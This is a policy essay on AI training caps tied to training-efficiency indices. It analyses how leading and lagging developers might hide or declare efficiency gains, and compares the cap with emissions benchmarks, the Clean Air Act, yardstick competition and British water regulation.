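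The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the capabilities that matter. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks most other plausible measures are even easier to manipulate. Keeping the test text secret would help by preventing a developer from singling it out, but the developer could still make its model worse at predicting text in general.

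A regulator would therefore need auditors inside the company to read the training code, examine the data and train the model further to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a voluntary version of this. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. But this access does not make the results public, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative during its inspection.

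A compute cap is easier than a loss limit to enforce on developers who don't cooperate. Chips and electricity use give outsiders some idea of how much computation a site can perform, but nobody can measure a model's loss without running the model. A loss limit also doesn't keep training runs large enough to detect. If efficiency triples every year and reaching the limit takes 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP now, it will take only 3.7 × 10^22 in two years. A government that wanted to stop secret projects would still need a compute cap or some other control on chips.

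### Progress that developers save up

A limit on loss stops developers from using better pretraining methods to build better base models, but not from discovering those methods. If efficiency triples every year, a laboratory held at the limit for two years could reach nine times the effective compute when the limit ended, using no more FLOP than it needed at the start. If it also quadrupled its training compute each year, as developers have done, it could reach 144 times. Larsen and colleagues call such a reserve an overhang. Somebody could also steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement.

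The same thing happens under any compute cap that falls fast enough to hold effective compute steady, so this is not a reason to prefer a common cap. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates a reserve. For example, if companies moved chips from research to other work, they could later move them back.

Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues support the limit. They analyse a simple version where companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. This delay would give people more time to prepare, and the reserve does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Governments or companies might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Larsen and colleagues expect that others would notice flagrant cheating and improve the rule, and that an agreed standard for pretraining would make it easier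 to add limits on later training. Their support assumes that a reasonable third party would judge compliance. They would support the limit much more strongly if the agreement also restricted research into better pretraining methods, as the MIRI draft would.

Their case is much stronger for a short delay than for a lasting cap. At Ivanov's rate, models with the same loss would gain fewer than two index points in three months but about 21 in three years, nearly the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

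## How leaders and laggards respond, and what other regulators chose

Once developers know whose efficiency lowers the cap, they may change what they invent, publish or admit to. Suppose the leading laboratory in the earlier example finds a method that doubles its efficiency from 30 to 60. The next table shows the effect on that laboratory and on a rival that uses the best public recipe. The last two columns give the maximum effective compute each can reach before and after the discovery, as a multiple of the 10^25 FLOP target.

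| Index tracks | What the leader does | Cap | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Declares the method to the regulator | falls from 3.3 × 10^23 to 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/6 |
| Leader | Hides it | stays at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1 to 2 | stays at 1/3 |
| Best public recipe | Publishes it, and the rival adopts it | falls from 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3 to 3 | stays at 1 |
| Best public recipe | Keeps it secret | stays at 10^24 FLOP | 3 to 6 | stays at 1 |
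| Median developer | Keeps it secret from rivals | stays at 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 to 12 | stays at 2 |

If the index tracks the leader, declaring the method saves the laboratory money, because it can train the same model with half the computation. Hiding the method lets it train a better model instead, but this would be difficult to do for long, since inspectors would become suspicious of a model much better than the cap should allow.

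Either way, the leader's advantage over its rival grows from threefold to sixfold, so a company that cared only about staying ahead might be willing to declare the method. It would be eager to if, for example, customers wouldn't pay for a model with less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, because the lower cap would then push the rival out of the market.

As earlier sections explained, developers benefit from secrecy when the index tracks public methods, while the leader's discoveries don't change a median index. Under a median index, the developer in the middle has the reason to hide progress from the regulator. Suppose the median developer in the earlier population, with efficiencies of 30, 10, 5, 4 and 2, improves from 5 to 8. The cap falls to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, so that developer stays exactly at the target. It exceeds the target only if its efficiency rises above 10, when another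 developer becomes the median.

Laggards can't make up for poor methods by buying more chips, because the cap applies to them too. A developer with an efficiency of 2 could multiply its effective compute by 5 with the best public recipe, or by 15 with the leader's original methods. It could try to license or steal those methods, or hire the people who know them. Pilz and colleagues already expect competitors, governments and terrorist groups to try to steal the parameters of leading models. A strict cap would also make training methods a more valuable target.

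### The ratchet effect

Suppose a factory earns £1 for every unit it makes above its target. If it makes ten extra units, it earns £10 this year. But if the planners then raise its target by five units for good, it will earn £5 less each year and will have lost the whole gain after two years. Its managers may do better by holding back output. This is the ratchet effect mentioned earlier, in which good results push the target up and it rarely comes down again.

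Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, writes that economic planners almost universally use current performance to set future targets. In his model, an enterprise weighs today's reward against tougher targets later. For a training cap, this trade-off depends on how often the regulator revises the index. A leader that doubles its efficiency just after an annual revision can exceed the target for nearly a year before the cap adjusts. Slower revisions reward innovation more but also let the excess last longer.

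Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments on labour markets, where employers may respond to higher output by demanding more or cutting pay. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition and almost none with it. A developer facing a single national regulator is probably closer to the case without competition, unless it can credibly threaten to move abroad.

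Competition between developers also changes their incentives. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, studied a regulator that sets one environmental standard for a whole industry. The firms invest in cheaper ways to comply, the regulator observes the results and revises the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. Innovating cuts a firm's costs but also leads the regulator to tighten the standard. The firm may still gain if the stricter standard is more expensive for its rivals to meet.

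In Puller's numerical example, a monopolist stops innovating altogether when the regulator can revise the standard afterwards. Regulation then achieves 83% of the possible welfare gain, compared with 98% when the regulator can commit to a standard in advance. With two competing firms, the regulator's inability to commit lowers innovation only from 0.10 to 0.08 on the model's scale, and regulation still achieves 99% of the possible gain. The firms keep innovating because one that held back would leave its rival free to raise its costs.

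This depends on rivals being unable to copy the innovation. When 40% of each firm's technology reaches the other, innovation falls to 0.04, and at 80% it stops. Puller warns that the results are sensitive to the assumed costs and demand, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI. But the pattern suggests that a leader might support a cap based on its own efficiency if its secrets are well protected, and would resist one if its methods leak quickly.

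Analysts accused American car makers of delaying emissions technology in the 1970s to hold off stricter standards. Whirlpool, by contrast, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger regulation. DuPont, which was ahead in developing alternatives to ozone-damaging chemicals, planned to phase out its production of those chemicals early. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt its competitors.

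In Puller's model, less innovation is a loss to society, but a regulator trying to hold AI capability steady might welcome it. The MIRI draft agreement deliberately restricts research into more efficient training. The ratchet effect helps such a regulator if it discourages the research, but if laboratories do the research anyway and conceal the results, the regulator loses control of the cap and may not notice.

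### Yardstick competition

A regulator can avoid punishing a firm for its own success by basing the firm's target on other firms' results. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, proposed this for monopolies such as local utilities. Each firm's price depends on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. A firm that cuts its own costs keeps the savings because its price doesn't change. In Shleifer's model, every firm therefore makes the socially efficient effort to reduce costs.

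The equivalent for a training cap would be:

developer's cap = target / mean efficiency of the other developers

This works fairly well with five similar developers. If their efficiencies are 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11, the most efficient can reach 1.13 times the target and the least efficient 0.88 times. If the most efficient doubles its efficiency to 22, its own cap stays the same, so it can reach 2.26 times the target. The three developers at 10, which could previously reach exactly the target, can then reach only 0.78 times the target.

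The rule works badly when two developers differ greatly in efficiency. If their efficiencies are 30 and 5, the more efficient one gets a cap based on 5 and can reach six times the target, while the less efficient one gets a cap based on 30 and can reach only a sixth of it. The rule turns a sixfold difference in efficiency into a 36-fold difference in permitted capability, whereas a common cap would keep the difference sixfold.

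Collusion is also more tempting when there are few developers. If two developers each have an efficiency of 10 and both report 5, each doubles the other's cap. If there are five such developers and one reports 5 while the others report 10, it raises each rival's cap by only 14% and gains nothing itself.

Shleifer extends the theory to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe. His example is Medicare, the US health programme for older people, which pays hospitals by diagnosis group so that a hospital treating difficult cases isn't compared directly with one treating simple ones. A regulator could similarly adjust for AI developers' run size or access to data. But efficiency varies so much even between one company's models that these adjustments would probably leave most of the difference between developers unexplained.

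A water company that beats its yardstick is rewarded with more profit, but a laboratory that beats its yardstick is rewarded with a model above the target, which is what the cap is supposed to prevent.

### European emissions trading and the best 10%

The European Union's emissions trading system requires industrial plants to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent in other gases, that they emit. The number of free allowances a plant receives depends on a benchmark for each product. Every company gets some, but those with emissions above the benchmark have to buy more (European Commission, 2026).

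*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (European Commission, 2026) sets 54 benchmarks for 2026–30. For each, the Commission calculated the average emissions per unit of output of the 10% most efficient installations in 2021 and 2022. It compared this average with the benchmark's starting value for 2007–08 and extended the trend in a straight line to 2027–28. The law requires the total reduction over those 20 years to be between 6% and 50%.

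Extending the trend can make a benchmark stricter than the best plants' average, as happened for 35 of the 54 benchmarks. The best producers of grey cement clinker, the main ingredient of cement, emitted an average of 0.689 tonnes per tonne of product, but the new benchmark is 0.656.

Heat production shows why the Commission needed an upper limit on the reduction. The best tenth of installations averaged 7.2 tonnes per terajoule, far below the starting value of about 62. A straight line through those figures would have dropped below zero before 2028. The 50% limit kept the benchmark at 31.2, more than four times that average.

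Even this cut the heat benchmark sharply. Argus Media, a trade publisher, puts it 34% below its 2021–25 level, while the lime benchmark fell by only 4.41%. The regulation records that the Commission would propose more free allowances to address industry's concerns. The European Parliament's summary, *EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), describes the resulting proposal to change the heat and fuel benchmarks for the same years. A regulator who suddenly tightened an AI cap after a breakthrough could expect similar pressure.

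National governments collected the plants' data and submitted it by September 2024. The Commission checked that the data was complete and consistent and asked for corrections where necessary. It left out some plants because it could not attribute their emissions precisely to one product. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with distilled models.

The new values are based on data that were four years old in 2026 and will be eight years old in 2030. That may be acceptable in an industry where benchmarks fall by at most 2.5% of their starting value each year. If AI training efficiency tripled each year, an index four years out of date would be too low by a factor of 81.

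The Commission made an exception for steel. Plants that use direct reduction, a newer way to make iron, can receive free allowances under the hot metal benchmark, but the Commission left them out when calculating it. A company can therefore adopt the new process without making the benchmark stricter for everyone else. This makes sense if the regulator wants the new technology to spread, but an AI index that ignored breakthroughs in the same way would let their inventors exceed the target.

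Less efficient plants face a cost but can stay open if they pay it. Free allowances will cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to MLex's *EU proposes updated emissions trading system benchmarks worth €4bn for industry* (2026). The trade site Refindustry reports in *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* (2026) that free allowances should fall by more than 16% on average in 2026.

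Allocations can be cut further if the plants' combined entitlement exceeds the supply of free allowances. The European Parliament's research staff (EPRS, 2026) estimate that such cuts reduced free allocation by close to 14% on average between 2013 and 2020. The most efficient 10% of plants are now exempt, so any such cut falls on the rest.

These figures measure the cost to industry, not the benchmarks' effect on innovation. Firms would have had some reason to reduce emissions under any method of free allocation, because they could sell allowances they didn't need. Under a training cap, by contrast, a laggard that falls short of the reference cannot pay for extra compute unless the regulator allows trading, and trading could let a wealthy laboratory buy its way past the limit on dangerous models.

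### The US Clean Air Act and the best 12%

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act regulates toxic air pollution, most directly from any "major source", meaning a site that could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. The rule in the U.S. Code (2014) sets a minimum strictness for each industry. For existing sources, the standard must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. New sources have to match the best-controlled similar source. A copy of the Code checked in February 2026 has the same 12% rule.

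The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says the aim is to make higher-emitting plants match what others already achieve. The agency can set a standard stricter than the minimum after considering cost, but it can't use cost to justify a weaker one.

AI has so few major developers that the rule for small categories could turn a cap based on the best performers into one based on the average developer. Mertens and colleagues studied ten major developers, so the best five would be half of them. With only five developers, the best five would be all of them. If their efficiencies were 30, 10, 5, 4 and 2, the average would be 10.2 and the cap would be 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would let the leader reach almost three times the target.

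Missing data could also weaken the standard. For categories with many sources, the law counts only those whose emissions the agency knows. For categories with few sources, it also counts those whose emissions the agency could reasonably find out. An AI law should follow the second approach and give the regulator power to obtain the figures. Otherwise the most efficient laboratory could keep its results out of the reference by not reporting them.

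The Clean Air Act also excludes from the 12% average any source that first reached the strictest achievable emissions level within 18 months before the agency proposed the standard, or within 30 months before it issued the standard, whichever date is later. This prevents one plant's new equipment from tightening the standard for its whole industry at once. In AI, where efficiency may triple in 12 months, a similar exclusion would leave out much of the progress that the index is meant to measure.

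Congress also gave laggards time to comply. Existing plants have up to three years, and a regulator can add a year if a plant needs it to install equipment. The President can exempt a plant for two years at a time if the technology isn't available and national security requires it. The agency must review each standard at least every eight years. The compliance deadlines suggest that Congress expected compliance to be slow and expensive, but they don't show how much it cost or whether it led to better technology.

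As a reward for acting early, a plant that cut its toxic emissions by 90%, or 95% for particles, before the agency proposed a standard could meet an alternative limit for six years. The law tried to prevent cheating by requiring verifiable base-year emissions and rejecting any base year in which emissions were artificially high. An index that starts at 1 would need a similar safeguard, because a developer that looked inefficient at the start would later appear to have improved faster.

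### British water companies and the moving frontier

In England and Wales, 16 regional monopolies supply most water and sewerage services. Every five years their regulator, Ofwat, decides how much revenue each may collect. Companies that disagree can ask the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to decide again. Five did so after the 2024 review, asking for £2.7 billion on top of the £26.6 billion Ofwat had allowed them.

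The CMA's *Water PR24 References Final Determinations* (2026) separates two kinds of efficiency. "Catch-up efficiency" is what a company could save by matching its more efficient peers. The "frontier shift" is the improvement expected from the whole sector, including its best companies. A simplified version of the calculation is:

allowance = predicted cost × catch-up factor × (1 − yearly frontier shift)^years

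The CMA's *Base Costs Modelling Working Paper* (2025) describes the catch-up comparison as using the upper quartile, the level that the most efficient quarter of companies reach or beat. If the regulator predicts that a company will need £100 million a year, and companies at the upper quartile spend 5% less than predicted, the catch-up adjustment lowers the allowance to £95 million. A frontier shift of 1% a year then lowers it to £90.3 million after five years.

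Ofwat's *Response to Common issues on expenditure allowances* (2025) defended the 1% figure. The CMA reduced it to 0.7%, according to *Reflecting on final determinations by the CMA on 2024 price review*, a commentary by the environmental services company Adler and Allan. The lower figure would raise the allowance in the example to £91.7 million. The law firm Ashurst reports that British gas and electricity networks also have a 1% yearly target for 2026–31.

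An AI regulator could likewise separate level from rate, measuring the level of typical practice once and then raising the index at the rate the frontier improves. Unlike a cap that followed the median, this one would keep tightening when the leader pulled ahead. But the regulator could not safely fix the rate for five years. If it assumed threefold annual progress and the true rate was tenfold, the cap would be more than 400 times too high by the end.

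Companies supply much of the evidence and know which parts of it help them. Ofwat complained that companies pointed out where costs had risen but not where costs had fallen. The CMA reduces this problem because it can review any part of the decision, including parts a company doesn't want reviewed, so an appeal can lower the company's allowance. According to the CMA's press release, Northumbrian Water received less money for running costs and more for financing costs, with no overall change. The same rule would discourage AI developers from appealing against every cut in the cap.

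Thames Water's *Response to Working paper 26* argues that the CMA relied on a single statistical model, and that other reasonable versions would change the catch-up challenge. *Response to Working Paper 26* by Water UK, the industry's trade body, warns that companies would replace fewer pipes, causing more leaks and interruptions. Both respondents have an interest in higher allowances, but the warning has some merit. A regulator can mistake necessary spending for inefficiency, and an AI training cap could similarly treat the extra compute a developer uses to make its model safer as inefficiency.

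The British government plans to replace Ofwat with a new regulator in England whose staff would specialise in individual companies. Pollution, ageing pipes and weak company finances all contributed to that decision, so the decision is weak evidence against yardsticks, but it suggests that comparisons alone were not enough, even with 16 companies that do much the same work.

### Which developers matter for risk

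None of these regulators holds every existing firm to the standard of the single best performer. They can be lenient because a firm that beats the yardstick does no harm, whereas under a training cap the harm may come from the most efficient firm.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer that spends as much as before gets a better model. Leaders therefore discover new capabilities while smaller developers catch up with old ones. The theory combines better algorithms with cheaper chips, but either can produce both effects.

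A cap that tracks the most efficient developer stops the performance effect at the target. The access effect continues below it, because reaching the target takes less computation each year and chips become cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe a similar pattern in technologies that reach a natural performance ceiling. Software for recognising handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room to improve, so smaller developers could catch up. Under a legal ceiling, every developer with good enough methods could eventually build a model close to the target. The regulator would therefore have to choose a level that is safe even when many developers can reach it.

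Under a cap that tracks the median developer, the leader can keep finding new capabilities if it improves faster than the median. Its rivals could not lawfully catch up by buying chips, so the new capabilities would spread mainly through better methods, theft or the leader's decision to release a model. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer cannot undo the release of a model's parameters. A regulator who chose this cap would have to watch the leader's releases closely.

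One argument for letting the leader stay ahead is that its stronger models could find weaknesses in software before criminals exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity but may fail where attack is easier than defence. For example, a very good protein model might not find a treatment for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse one. The argument also assumes that the leader can control its own model, which supporters of a strict cap doubt.

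Overall, their analysis supports the earlier case for tracking the most efficient developer when the main fear is a new and uncontrollable capability. But some dangerous systems would take too little compute to train for either kind of cap to stop them. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3.

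### Averages, delays and licences

A regulator could try to combine the strictness of tracking the leader with better treatment of everyone else. The simplest compromise is to average the efficiencies of the top few developers, and the European and American rules both do a version of this. In the worked example, the three most efficient developers have efficiencies of 30, 10 and 5, which average 15. The cap is therefore 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and the leader can reach twice the target.

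If the leader doubles its efficiency to 60, the mean rises to 25 and the leader can reach 2.4 times the target. It keeps a fifth of the gain it would have made with a fixed cap, which is some reward for declaring a discovery, though it would still gain more by hiding it. When the top developers are this unequal, the leader dominates the average and the compromise changes less than it seems to. The compromise works better when the developers' efficiencies are close together. If all three had an efficiency of 30 and one doubled, that one could reach 1.5 times the target.

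Letting laggards follow an older cap needs more care for AI training than in pollution law. Suppose the cap is based on the leader's efficiency, which triples each year and was 10 a year ago. Under last year's cap, a laggard with an efficiency of 2 could use 10^24 FLOP and reach a fifth of the target, instead of a fifteenth under the current cap. With the three-year delay in the Clean Air Act, it could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reach 1.8 times the target.

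A delay is safe only if the laggard is less efficient today than the leader was at the start of the delay. If efficiency triples each year, the laggard in the example is about two and a half years behind, but it might not stay that far behind. A factory needs years to replace its equipment, whereas a developer that buys or steals a better method could use it in its next training run. The regulator would have to end the delay as soon as the developer's methods improved, and the developer would have a strong incentive not to report the improvement.

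The regulator could also reward the leader for declaring a discovery, as the Clean Air Act rewarded early reductions. Letting the leader keep the old cap for six months as a reward would be dangerous, because a laboratory that had doubled its efficiency could use those months to train a model at twice the target. A cash payment would avoid that risk, but it would have to be large to compete with the commercial value of a better model.

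Licensing the reference recipe addresses the laggards' complaint more directly. If the cap tracks the leader and laggards can use the leader's methods, a laggard can rise from a fifteenth of the target to the full target. No company exceeds the target, and the strict cap no longer limits less efficient companies to much weaker models.

The owner of the recipe would then have power over its rivals. Puller describes how the oil company Unocal researched cleaner petrol and filed for a patent in 1990. In June 1991 it showed California's air regulator that certain changes to petrol could reduce emissions fairly cheaply, but didn't mention the patent application. That November the regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the application. Unocal announced in 1995 that it would charge royalties, and courts allowed it to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed the patent.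 An AI regulator should require the leader to disclose its patents and agree a price before its recipe enters the index.

The leader would also lose its trade secrets. American pollution law protects such secrets when it requires new control measures, and an AI law that forced a laboratory to share its methods would have to compensate the laboratory. In Puller's model, firms stop innovating when rivals can copy most of their technology. A regulator who wants training efficiency to stop rising might welcome that, but forced sharing would give the leader another reason to hide its best methods and license the second-best.

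Wider access also creates a safety problem. The recipe could leak from any additional licensee to people who ignore the cap, who could then reach the target with much smaller training runs. The regulator could limit licences to companies that accept inspections and strong security. For many laggards, paying to use the leader's finished model would be a better solution. They would get the capability without the recipe, and the leader could still refuse dangerous requests, but the laggards would depend on a competitor.
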